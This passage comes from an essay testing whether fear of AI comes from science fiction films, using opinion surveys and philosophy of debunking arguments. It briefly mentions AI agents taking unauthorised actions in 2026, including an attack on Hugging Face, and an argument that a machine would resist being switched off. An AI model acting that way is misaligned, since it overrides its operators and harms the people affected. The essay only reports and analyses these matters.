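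Almost all the rise came in less than eight months, between a survey in December 2022 and another in the summer of 2023. By then *2001* was 55 years old, *The Terminator* was nearly 40 and *The Matrix* was 24. The stock of films had hardly changed, so it can't by itself explain a sudden rise in worry. Meanwhile, AI had changed a great deal. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, and over the following months many Americans tried it or read about it.

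A few new AI films came out in that period. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, opened in January 2023, and the first *Mission: Impossible* film to feature the Entity opened in July. But the rise in worry was much too big for extra viewing to explain. If worry follows a bell curve, a rise from 37% to 52% means the average moved by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. In the 2015 survey of American fears, the correlation between science fiction viewing and fear of AI was 0.06. Even if viewing caused that entire correlation, the average American's viewing would have had to rise by more than six standard deviations, far more than the gap between a typical viewer and a devoted fan. Using the typical correlation from cultivation research (0.1), it would still have had to rise by almost four. The surveys asked different questions, so this calculation is rough, but the error would have to be huge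 for films to account for the rise.

The best reply is that films and news work together. On this view, films had given people the idea of dangerous AI years earlier, and ChatGPT prompted them to worry about it. The films would then be part of the cause even though they hadn't changed when worry grew.

This could well be true, but it would still mean that people became worried because of a real event. Worry should also have risen more among people who knew the films than among people who didn't, and Pew's question can't show whether it did. The closest evidence is the 2020 panel survey, in which regular science fiction viewers who also followed technology news became more favourable to AI, at a time when the news was fairly positive.

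This reply also doesn't easily explain the flat line after 2023. If alarming news sets off the template, three more years of news about AI should have pushed the figure higher. Perhaps the people who were easily alarmed had already become so. The survey question also misses growing fear among people who are already more concerned than excited, since they can become terrified without changing their answer. And the latest survey took place in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show the effect of that summer's incidents.

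### Young adults catch up

Worry rose among young adults even while the overall line was flat. In 2021, adults under 30 were less worried than other Americans. *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that 31% of them were more concerned than excited in 2021, 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, Pew found that most of the rise came in the first two years. Young adults are now about as worried as people in their thirties and forties and people over 65.

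Young adults went from being unusually relaxed about AI to being at least as worried as the average American within five years. If worry built up over a lifetime of films, as cultivation suggests, the order of the age groups should change more slowly than this. Older people should also be the most worried, since a 60-year-old could have seen *The Terminator* at the cinema and four decades of sequels and imitations since.

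It is much more likely that many people changed their minds as adults than that the whole rise came from newcomers who grew up with different stories. Some of the group is new, since anyone aged 18 to 22 in 2026 was too young for the 2021 survey. But those aged 23 to 29 in 2026, who make up seven of the group's 12 years of age, were already adults in 2021. If their views had stayed the same, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the whole group up to 55%.

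Concern about jobs is one plausible reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 12 points, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with a rise of seven points among all adults. Young people are also more pessimistic than their elders about what AI will do to people's thinking and relationships. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% of under-30s expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 58% expected it to make them worse at forming relationships, compared with about four in ten people aged 65 and over in each case.

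Young people may pick up killer-robot stories from games and internet jokes, which a survey of film viewing would not count. But that exposure could explain the recent rise in worry only if it had grown sharply since 2024, when ChatGPT was already well known and jokes about Skynet were old.

### Women worry more

Women are warier of AI than men are. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and found that 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

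If science fiction explained this difference, women would have to watch more of it, but surveys of film taste generally find that men like the genre more. Those surveys and the ones about AI questioned different people, so they can't show whether the particular women who worry are the ones who avoid science fiction. But the 2020 panel measured both science fiction viewing and support for AI in the same people, and women's support fell relative to that of men who watched the same amount.

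Watching science fiction doesn't explain why women worry about AI more than men do. Suppose men watch half a standard deviation more science fiction than women, and films account for the entire correlation of 0.06. Films would then make the share of worried men about one percentage point higher than the share of worried women. The share is actually higher among women, and the gap is probably several times as large.

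The same film might affect men and women differently. Women tend to report more worry than men about many kinds of risk, so a woman who has seen one *Terminator* film might come away more worried than a man who has seen all of them. Films could then frighten both sexes, but something else would explain most of the difference in worry between them.

Women may also expect less from AI than men do because they think it is designed with somebody else in mind, an explanation that doesn't involve films. McClain and colleagues surveyed the public and 1,013 AI experts, and the gap between men and women was even wider among the experts. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and 81% of men and 64% of women thought it would benefit them personally. Three-quarters of all the experts said that the people who design AI take men's perspectives into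 account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said this about women's perspectives.

### Education points both ways

In the 2015 survey, less educated Americans were more afraid of AI. Lee and colleagues (2024) later found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) cite this study in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* and suggest that such people may approach the technology more critically.

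The two results may differ because the researchers asked about different things. The 2015 score included robots and job losses, which might worry a warehouse worker more than a lawyer, while ChatGPT might worry the lawyer more. Education is a poor test of the debunking explanation without good figures on whether graduates watch more science fiction than non-graduates. If they watch more, the 2015 result is evidence against the explanation and the later result is evidence for it. If they watch less, the reverse is true.

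### Countries that share the films but not the fear

In the 2019 survey of eight countries, Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". They counted an answer as worried if it mentioned, for example, fear, surveillance, job losses or AI taking over. About a third of respondents gave worried answers in Canada (33%), Australia (31%), France (31%) and the United States (30%). The proportion was lower in Brazil (21%) and much lower in South Korea (14%), Nigeria (11%) and India (9%).

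Hollywood's influence doesn't easily explain the results from South Korea. American blockbusters are popular there, as they are in the first four countries, but South Koreans were less than half as likely to express worry. Hollywood could still explain the worry in the other four. South Korea had the highest share of answers that Kelley and colleagues classed as futuristic (38%), a group that included robots and film characters as well as words such as "advanced". Many South Koreans also mentioned home automation and AI assistants, and they were more likely than people in any other country surveyed to describe AI as useful.

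Indian films have killer robots too, so the low level of worry in India is hard to explain by saying that Indians mostly watch Indian films instead of Hollywood ones. In *Enthiran*, a huge hit in 2010, a humanoid robot turns on its inventor and builds an army of copies of itself. If a popular film about a robot uprising were enough to make a country afraid of AI, more than 9% of the Indian respondents should have sounded worried.

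Some of the difference between countries comes from how Kelley and colleagues recruited people. They used online panels, which overrepresent city dwellers in Brazil, India and Nigeria. The Indian respondents had an average age of 30 and 70% were men, whereas the Americans averaged 44 and were evenly split between men and women. But the sex ratio alone could not have produced much of the gap. Even if women were ten percentage points more likely than men to express worry, giving the Indian sample the same share of women as the American one would raise the share of Indian respondents who expressed worry by only about two points. A bigger problem may be that respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please the researcher.

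The differences have persisted in more recent surveys. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025 than in the United States. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea.

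Attitudes have also moved in different directions since ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), drawing on Ipsos polls in 30 countries, reports that people in many of them became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to agree that the benefits of AI products and services outweigh the drawbacks. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT triggered fears people had learned from films, because both the films and ChatGPT reached most of these countries. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a person can become more worried about AI and still think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

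Someone who blames science fiction can answer that the stories also differ between countries. East Asian children have grown up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy, the boy robot of Japanese comics and cartoons, and perhaps these offset the influence of hostile machines such as Skynet in the Terminator films. If so, fiction would explain why South Korea is calm as well as why America is worried. This is the debunker's strongest argument about differences between countries, and it fits Kelley and colleagues' suggestion that popular portrayals may account for some of the differences they found. They recommend measuring this formally, which would mean comparing how much friendly and hostile fiction people in each country see.

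Until someone does that, other explanations, such as economic hope, fit the same pattern. In Nigeria, 78% expected AI to improve health care and about 4% expected it to make it worse, compared with 56% and 12% across all eight countries. People who live far from a doctor have more to gain from AI that can give medical advice. People in Brazil, India and Nigeria were also about twice as likely as those in the richer countries to think that AI would be mostly good for society.

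Trust in government is another possible explanation for why worry about AI varies between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. People who trust their government to control a technology have less reason to fear it, although people who already like AI may also be more inclined to say that their government can regulate it.

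News coverage also differs between countries. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Cui and Wu (2019) in which Chinese people who used more media saw more benefits in AI but no more risks, perhaps because the government controls media content. Some causes of fear may have little to do with nationality. Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found that fear of AI was associated with neuroticism, a general tendency to worry, in both China and Germany.

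Eight countries, or even 30, are too few to separate all these influences. South Korea differs from the United States in its cartoons, but also in its economy, politics and number of factory robots. The comparison still shows that people in a country can watch a lot of Hollywood films without worrying as much as Americans do.

### Does worry fade as people learn about AI?

A fear that came from films should weaken as people find out what real AI is like. Americans' worry about AI did not fall between 2024 and early 2026, although they had plenty of opportunity to find out. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that the proportion who had used a chatbot rose from 33% to 49% over that period. The proportion who said they had heard or read a lot about AI also rose, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Kennedy and colleagues.

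Young adults are the clearest example. They use AI more than older people do, and the share of them who had heard a lot about it rose from 33% in 2022 to 62% in 2025. Their worry has also grown more than any other age group's since 2021.

Using AI could still have a calming effect. Suppose trying a chatbot lowered a person's chance of being more concerned than excited by 20 percentage points. With another 16% of the population using chatbots, national concern would have fallen by only about three points, and bad news could easily have cancelled that out. The debunker can also point out that hearing a lot about AI is different from understanding it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may know no more than before about whether a future system could escape human control.

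Studies that compare individuals give some evidence that familiarity reduces worry. Brauner and colleagues mention research in which people who were more familiar with AI, or more competent with technology, trusted AI more. They also cite a meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues (2024), which found that familiarity was associated with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for knowledge of ChatGPT. People choose how much to learn about AI, so, as with the surveys of film viewers, liking AI may be the cause of familiarity rather than its result.

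A *deliberative poll* would be a better test. The organisers question a random sample of the public, bring them together for a day or two with balanced briefing papers and experts on different sides, and then ask the same questions again. They would also need to question a similar group who had not attended, to be sure that the briefings caused any change. If films are behind the fear of a takeover, that fear should fall noticeably once people have learned how AI systems work, while worries about jobs or misinformation might stay the same or grow. If the fear of a takeover rose instead, it would be hard to argue that the fear depended on ignorance of the real technology.

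### What experts think

The comparison that most favours the debunking explanation is between the public and people who work on AI. In the 2024 surveys by McClain and colleagues, 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

The experts' gender mix explains little of the gap between them and the public. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and most were men, who tend to be more optimistic about AI. If half had been women, the share who were more excited than concerned would have fallen from 47% to about 42%, still nearly four times the public's figure.

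Brauner and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements from a list of 71 about what AI might do in the next ten years. On a scale from −100 to 100, the public's ratings averaged 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the academics' averaged 19 and 15. Academics also gave less weight to risk when they judged whether a development would be good or bad overall.

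The academics generally thought AI's achievements more likely than the public did, but some of the biggest exceptions were statements that resemble film plots. The public thought it more likely than the academics did that AI would destroy humanity and that humans would no longer be able to control it. This seems to support the debunking explanation especially well, since we would expect it if films had misled the public and professional knowledge had corrected the error. But the public also thought it more likely that AI would make people lonely, which films like *The Terminator* don't obviously explain. And the academics were an imperfect sample of experts, since Brauner and colleagues recruited them partly through their own contacts, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

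Experts and the public also disagree about technologies that have no fictional equivalent of Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films. Siegrist and colleagues (2007) found that ordinary people saw more risk in nanotechnology than experts did, and that differences in knowledge did not fully account for this, because the two groups also had different values. Research on nuclear waste found something similar. So a gap between experts and the public over AI is not evidence that films caused it.

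The gap also doesn't show which group is mistaken. People who say whether they are more concerned or excited are partly describing their own prospects, and both groups may be right about theirs. In McClain and colleagues' surveys, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. An AI researcher whose salary has doubled and an illustrator who has lost her clients can agree on the facts about the technology and still feel differently about it.

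Experts should have an advantage on questions of fact, particularly about how AI systems work. But knowing how to train a system doesn't make someone an authority on unemployment or friendship. People who expect AI to go well are also more likely to make a career of it, so some experts may have been optimists before they learned anything about it. And people whose income depends on a technology have a motive to think well of it. The experts may still be right, and the public may be overestimating the danger, but finding out would require examining the experts' reasons.

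Those reasons don't always make experts less worried than the public. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of truck drivers (62% against 33%), and slightly more likely to be highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%). Experts' views also varied with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

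## If science fiction did cause the fear, would that discredit it?

The surveys and experiments on science fiction found at most a small effect on fear of AI. But even if they missed a large one, and films are the reason most worried people worry, the debunker would still need to show that a fear with this origin deserves no weight.

Philosophers have long argued about whether a belief's origin can discredit it, usually with religion or morality in mind. Most accept that the origin rarely shows the belief to be false, but many think it can show that the person has no good reason to hold it.

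### Explaining a mistake before finding one

*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) illustrates the genetic fallacy (judging a claim merely by its origin) with a hypothetical politician who takes a position on gun control only because she has learned from a study that voters would not otherwise elect her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, nor would it be right just because she had taken it bravely, at the cost of campaign donations.

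The danger of AI depends on what AI systems can do and on how people build and use them. The source of a person's worry doesn't change any of that.

Good ideas can start in odd places. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. Chemists have since tested the ring in other ways, so nobody now accepts or rejects it because of the dream. Philosophers call the way someone arrives at an idea the *context of discovery*, and the grounds for accepting it the *context of justification*. According to *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010), philosophers have widely agreed on the importance of this distinction since Hans Reichenbach published a book about it in 1938, and have traditionally said that confusing the two commits the genetic fallacy.

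In 1941 C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, complained about the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he became so silly. Lewis called this *Bulverism* after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that he will never need to refute anyone.

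Lewis thought this was the wrong order. If a man believes he has a lot of money in the bank, studying his wishes won't show whether he is right. Somebody has to check his sums first. If they are wrong, his wishes may help explain the error. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes the distinction behind this. All beliefs have causes, Lewis wrote, but some causes are reasons, and "Bulverism tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons".

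Some people who blame films for the fear of AI also examine whether the danger is real. In 2019, Yoshua Bengio and Edward Grefenstette gave the BBC technical reasons to doubt the danger, and used films to explain why much of the public disagreed. If they had mentioned only the films, they would have been Bulverists, people who dismiss a belief because of why someone holds it without checking whether it is true. Worried people can do this too, for instance if they dismiss Jensen Huang's optimism because he sells chips and never look at his arguments.

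### When an origin does count

A person accused of getting a fear of AI from a film may reply that the accuser is committing the genetic fallacy. That reply works against someone who claims to have shown that AI is safe, but not against someone who claims only that the frightened person has no good reason to think AI dangerous.

A woman who decides what to believe by flipping a coin can't reasonably keep her belief once she realises where it came from, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses this example to explain what he calls an "off track" process, one that does not follow the truth. Most such processes are less random than a coin. If a doting mother would admire her son whatever he did, her admiration is not evidence of how he behaves. According to the off-track premise, film-makers are like her, because they would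 have made AI a villain whatever AI was really like.

The coin-flipper's discovery is an *undermining defeater*, information that removes a person's reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that the belief is false. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in a flat, and the tenant learns that it goes off whenever anyone makes toast. He has an undermining defeater, because he no longer has much reason to think there is a fire, though there may be one. If he searches every room and finds no smoke, he has a rebutting defeater.

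Learning that a fear of AI came from films can remove a reason for thinking AI dangerous, but finding evidence that AI is safe requires examining AI itself.

Tracing the fear to films would give us reason to think it is false only if films produced false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. His examples include teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything, and an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction about someone's life. By contrast, he points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. A belief that came from the toy is therefore unjustified, but probably no more likely to be false than it was before anyone shook the ball.

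Film plots, like the astrologer's predictions, are detailed. Anyone who expects a military computer called Skynet to build an army of metal skeletons is almost certainly wrong, but a prediction that specific would probably be wrong wherever it came from. The claim that advanced AI could do serious harm is much vaguer and could come true in many ways, so its appearance in films is no reason to think it false.

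A few philosophers deny that a belief's origins can even undermine it. Ronald Dworkin held that a person either has good reasons for a belief or doesn't, and that someone who has them can consider herself lucky that her upbringing led her to them. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Vavova replies that this view would let people ignore even the most damning evidence that they had gone wrong. A woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, just as she should if she read in an atlas that the capital is Augusta.

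Vavova's main example is closer to the case of films. You watch a short video in a laboratory, then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. You find the data compelling and buy your grandmother a dog. The experimenters later tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but they can't say which half you were in.

Replying that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky to see the ordinary video would be a poor answer, because it relies on the judgement that the letter has called into question. A film fan reasons just as badly if she says that AI is dangerous, so she was lucky to have watched films that led her to believe it. Vavova argues that people in this position should set aside the disputed belief and the arguments for it, and ask whether the rest of what they know gives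 them good reason to think they are mistaken. To the extent that it does, they should become less confident.

The debunker also needs evidence that a film probably caused somebody's fear. Saying that it might have does little to undermine the fear. Vavova compares a friend who remarks that you might both be brains in vats with a friend who confesses that he flipped a coin to decide whether to turn you into a brain in a vat. Only the second friend gives you evidence that something has probably gone wrong.

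How much confidence people should lose in their fear depends on how likely it is that science fiction caused it. If films caused the whole link that the 2015 American survey found between viewing and fear, heavy viewing would have caused the fear in only about 11% of frightened heavy viewers (six in every 53, in a population where half are afraid). This is far below the 50% chance in the pet experiment, although the proportion would be much higher if the causal premise were true in its strongest form.

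Under Vavova's principle, people should doubt a belief only when they have good reason to suspect an error. They don't have to prove that they are reliable before they believe anything. She explains that the philosopher Roger White is suspicious of any such requirement because nobody can check their own reasoning without reasoning, so it would leave us doubting everything.

In some cases in between, the evidence of influence is uncomfortable but not strong. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence gives a person reason to worry about a belief but not to give it up. Many film fans who fear AI are probably in this position. They can't tell how much the films affected them, and examining the evidence about AI more closely would be more useful than trying to remember.

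### Being part of the cause is not enough

A film can help cause a belief without discrediting it. Kahane observes that if Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. That doesn't weaken his grounds for the theory. Similarly, a girl might see *The Terminator*, become curious about computers and end up testing AI systems for a living. Without the film, she might never have worried about AI. But if the tests convinced her that the worry was justified, the film explains only how she came to run them.

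Kahane argues that a debunking explanation succeeds only if the belief comes entirely from processes that don't track the truth. So the debunker has to show that films produced the fear, that how films depict AI doesn't depend on whether it is dangerous, and that the frightened person has no other basis for the fear.

The cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his grounds for it. "You only fear AI because you read about an attack" is therefore a strange accusation, because reading about an attack is a way of getting evidence.

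The claim that films caused the fear can legitimately defeat one popular argument that AI is dangerous. Most Americans are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and someone might argue that so many people can't be worried about nothing. This argument treats the danger as the best explanation of the worry. Klement calls such arguments "self-referential abductive" because they infer that a belief is true from the fact that people hold it. A critic can answer one without committing any fallacy by offering a better explanation of why people hold the belief. If films explain the worry better than danger does, the number of worried people is no longer a reason to believe in the danger.

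### What one person's worry is worth

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see how far tracing worry about AI to films weakens that worry as evidence of danger. Suppose 1,000 worlds are developing AI, and AI is seriously dangerous in 100 of them. Someone who knew nothing else about one of these worlds would put the chance that AI is seriously dangerous there at 10%.

Suppose we ask one person, picked at random in each world, whether they worry about AI. There are no films about it, and people are fairly good judges, so 70% worry if the danger is real and 30% worry if it isn't. That gives 70 worriers in the dangerous worlds and 270 in the safe ones. If the person we ask is worried, the chance that their world is dangerous is 70 out of 340, or about 21%, roughly double the estimate before we asked.

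Next, suppose that films make 60% of people worry regardless of the danger, while the other 40% judge as before. In the dangerous worlds, the share who worry rises to 88% (the 60%, plus seven-tenths of the other 40%). In the safe worlds, it rises to 72%. That makes 88 worriers in the dangerous worlds and 648 in the safe ones, so the chance that a worried person's world is dangerous is 88 in 736, or about 12%.

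The debunker is right that the films have made the worry very weak evidence. Learning that someone is worried used to raise the estimate from 10% by 11 percentage points, and now raises it by two. But even if films frightened everybody, the estimate would only return to 10%, because you would learn nothing from the fact that someone was worried. One person's worry could lower the estimate below 10% only if people worried more often in the safe worlds than in the dangerous ones.

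A person's estimate of the risk depends heavily on their starting figure, which cannot be derived from the film explanation. A sceptic who starts from one in a million will end up close to that figure whether or not films caused the fear. A person who starts from 10% for good reasons still has a one in ten chance of serious danger to think about after discounting the fears of everyone frightened by films.

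Opinion polls are harder to interpret because they combine many people's answers. Using the same invented figures, suppose you ask ten people in one world, who have each made up their own minds, and seven are worried. Without films, seven in ten is what you would expect if AI were dangerous, and the chance of danger rises to about 77%. With films, it is close to what you would expect if AI were safe, and the chance falls to about 3%. The chance falls because of the three calm people. Films in this example can only add worry, so someone who stays calm in spite of them is still good evidence of safety.

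To argue from a poll that AI is safe, a debunker would need to know how many people films frighten and how many would worry if the danger were real. Nobody knows either number, and different estimates can reverse the conclusion. People also pick up opinions from one another, so the worries of ten friends may all come from one person's judgement.

### Evidence that does not come from films

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers she has taken it has lost her reason for the belief, even though the belief is true. She can get a reason back by checking a history book. After that, it doesn't matter that she took the pill, unless it affected how she reads.

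Suppose AI is dangerous in 100 of 1,000 imagined worlds, and AI systems fail a safety test in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones. Systems then fail in 60 dangerous worlds and 180 safe ones, so a failed test raises the chance of danger from 10% to 25%. Films do not affect whether a system fails the test, so the result is equally strong evidence however many films about dangerous AI people have seen.

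By October 2026, people had a good deal of evidence about AI that had nothing to do with fiction. AI laboratories had disclosed that their own agents had taken unauthorised actions, including the July attack on Hugging Face. Such incidents are evidence that developers can't always predict or contain what their systems do. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could take over the world, which would require far greater abilities and the failure of every attempt to stop it.

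Some developers publish risk reports about their own models. They have better access to the systems than anyone else, but they also have a commercial interest in how dangerous or well protected their products seem. Test results that outsiders can check therefore deserve more weight than a company's overall verdict. The letter that employees of AI companies published in July 2026 records the signers' opinions, so its value as evidence depends on what they had seen at work and how independently they had formed their views.

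Other experts are unconvinced, some because they doubt that present methods can produce machines as capable as people. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argue that machines would lack a survival instinct. If they are right, their argument is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think that a takeover won't happen. Others reply that a machine would not need an instinct to have a reason to avoid being switched off, since being off would stop it from achieving almost any goal it was pursuing.

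This dispute is about how AI systems behave, so neither side can win it by pointing to films. It also leaves room for different conclusions. For example, someone could study the incidents of 2026 and think a takeover is unlikely but still believe that companies should keep their agents under much tighter control.

### Starting with a film and finding reasons later

Suppose a man became afraid of AI at 14 because of *The Matrix*, and now, at 40, cites AI incidents and risk reports. Someone who says his fear came from a film is right about how it began. Whether that origin still discredits his fear depends on what has kept him afraid since.

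Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease did give Marx the idea, it may have led him to look for good reasons, and those reasons may have sustained the belief. A belief sustained in this way is no longer open to debunking. Kahane distinguishes this from *rationalisation*, in which the influence that produced the belief, and that does not track the truth, also determines which reasons a person finds convincing, so the belief can still be debunked.

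Even the *Matrix* fan may find it hard to tell which of these he is doing. One test is how he responds when the evidence changes. If laboratories went several years without a serious incident and he became less afraid, the evidence would seem to matter to him. If he stayed just as afraid and began saying the machines were hiding their plans, the film would better explain his fear. Accepting every alarming report at once but looking for faults in every reassuring one would also suggest the film's influence.

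Having evidence is not a complete defence. The participants in Vavova's pet experiment had evidence too, but hidden cues made them misread it. Films might do the same to someone reading about AI agents that attacked a company. With Skynet in mind, that reader may see the start of a rebellion, though the same facts would also fit a program that pursued its assigned task in a way nobody had thought to prevent.

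Other people can consider the man's case that AI is dangerous without first settling why he believes it. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A known liar's record matters when he says he saw a fire, because we are relying on his word, but not when he offers a proof in geometry, because we can check each step. In the same way, the man's love of *The Matrix* is relevant if he asks people to trust his sense that AI is dangerous, but not if he shows them a test result.

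A debunker could still insist that the man's own belief is unjustified, even if a good case for it exists. Kahane takes this distinction seriously, but he also asks why anyone who had lost their only reason for a belief would look for another, since people normally look for further support because they already have some reason to think a view is true. With AI, the possible harm is large enough to give people a reason to look, even after they learn that their fear came from an unreliable source.

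### Taking an expert's word

Most worried people will never read a risk report. They have heard that some experts are afraid, and they believe them. This is normal, since most of what we believe comes from the word of others, as Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. For example, few people have personally checked that smoking causes cancer.

People who rely on experts' testimony are more open to debunking than people who can assess the arguments themselves, because the origin of the experts' beliefs matters as well as the origin of their own. If an expert came to fear AI by testing AI systems, the people who trust him have indirect evidence for their fear, even if they couldn't explain it. This could protect even a *Terminator* fan from debunking, if he trusts a careful expert. But someone who has never seen a science fiction film could still be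 open to debunking if the expert he trusts got the fear from films.

Films could also influence which experts people believe. Someone who grew up with Skynet may find Bengio's recent warnings easier to accept than LeCun's doubts, because the warnings match a story she knows. If so, she can cite an expert in support of her fear, but she trusts that expert only because of the films. She could reduce the problem by choosing experts on other grounds, such as the accuracy of their past predictions, or by looking at what experts think as a group.

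AI experts are less frightened than the public, and few of those in Pew's 2024 survey were more concerned than excited about AI. So someone who generally defers to experts but is terrified of AI needs to explain why. But an expert can be more excited than concerned and still think there is a serious chance of disaster, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026. A reasonable person who followed expert opinion today might end up uncertain, and more worried than someone who had never thought about the subject.

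The number of experts on each side can also mislead. A hundred researchers who all read the same influential paper have not made a hundred separate discoveries, any more than a hundred people who saw the same film have. The same is true of sceptics, so counting experts is most useful when they have worked on different systems or reached their views by different methods.

### Wanting AI to slow down

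Not everyone who wants governments or companies to slow AI down expects a disaster. Americans who oppose an AI data centre in their community, for example, mostly object to local effects such as higher electricity bills. They would still have that objection if they were certain that no machine would ever seize power.

Other reasons for slowing AI depend on values. Someone may think it unfair for a few companies to make decisions about a technology that affects everybody, or for artists to lose work to systems that learned from their pictures. A person who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely can consistently hold either view. Many Americans also distrust AI companies, and they might want development to go slowly enough for somebody to check what the companies are doing.

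Showing that films caused a mistaken forecast doesn't show that people should stop wanting AI to slow down, since some may want this for reasons that don't depend on the forecast. To find out how many, pollsters could ask supporters of a slowdown whether they would still want one if they were sure that AI would always remain under human control. The debunking explanation wouldn't undermine the preferences of those who said yes.

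But those who said no should be willing to change their minds. A voter might support a halt to all AI research only because she expects a takeover within five years. If she has no good reason to expect one, she has no good reason to support the halt, which might delay new medicines and put people out of work. Calling her preference a matter of values would be a poor defence, because she values human survival, as nearly everybody does, and was wrong about what would protect it. If she raises fairness only after losing the argument about takeover, others may reasonably suspect her of rationalising.

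Even a preference that depends on a forecast doesn't always have to change when the forecast does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one voter thinks a slowdown is worthwhile if the chance of serious danger is above 15%. Another sets the threshold at 5%, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Both put the chance at 21%, then lower it to 12% after learning how many people films have frightened. The first voter should stop supporting the slowdown, but the second should continue because 12% is still above 5%.

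Distrust of AI companies is also partly a prediction. Someone who says the companies will cut corners could be mistaken, and could even have got the idea from science fiction. As with the fear of machines, the remedy is to check the prediction against evidence, and the companies' actual conduct is better evidence than any film.

Films might also shape values directly, and Kahane's argument suggests that these values would be easier to attack than forecasts. Kahane argues that the origin of a belief matters most when people have only an intuition to support it. A test or an incident can restore support for a forecast, but someone who feels that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies may have no further argument to give. If a film implanted that intuition, there may be nothing else to support it.

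As he points out, though, debunking a value in this way assumes that there are truths about values, and philosophers disagree about whether there are. Some preferences are also neither true nor false. A patient who would simply rather have a human nurse is not mistaken about anything, even if she got the idea from a film.

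## Is fiction cut off from the facts, and does the argument apply to optimism too?

The debunking explanation also depends on the off-track premise, that writers would tell the same stories about AI whether or not it was dangerous. Some of the best arguments for this premise come from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are known for warning that AI could be catastrophic.

### Why a good plot makes a poor forecast

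Screenwriters choose plots that people will want to watch. Bostrom, a philosopher, pointed out in 2002 that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and nobody to take its place. That might be more likely than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would make a dull film. People who judge the future by what they have seen on screen will therefore overestimate the probability of dramatic scenarios, an error Bostrom called *good-story bias*.

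Correcting for this bias should make us doubt a long war against robots, but also take more seriously the disasters that would make poor films. For example, companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take control back, without a villain or a battle. Bostrom thought the correction might even raise the total probability of a disaster that ends humanity. So a debunker who says films have made us too afraid needs to show that we overestimate the dramatic dangers by more than we underestimate the undramatic ones.

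Yudkowsky (2007) adds in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that even a writer who tried hard to be realistic could not produce a forecast. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes and admit to knowing nothing about the rest, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill it with details, down to the colour of a character's earrings. These details make the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024.

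The fallacy in Yudkowsky's title is treating a story as a past event we could learn from. Few people believe that *The Terminator* happened. But when someone suggests building a very clever AI, others reply that this led to nuclear war in the film, as though the film were the history of another planet.

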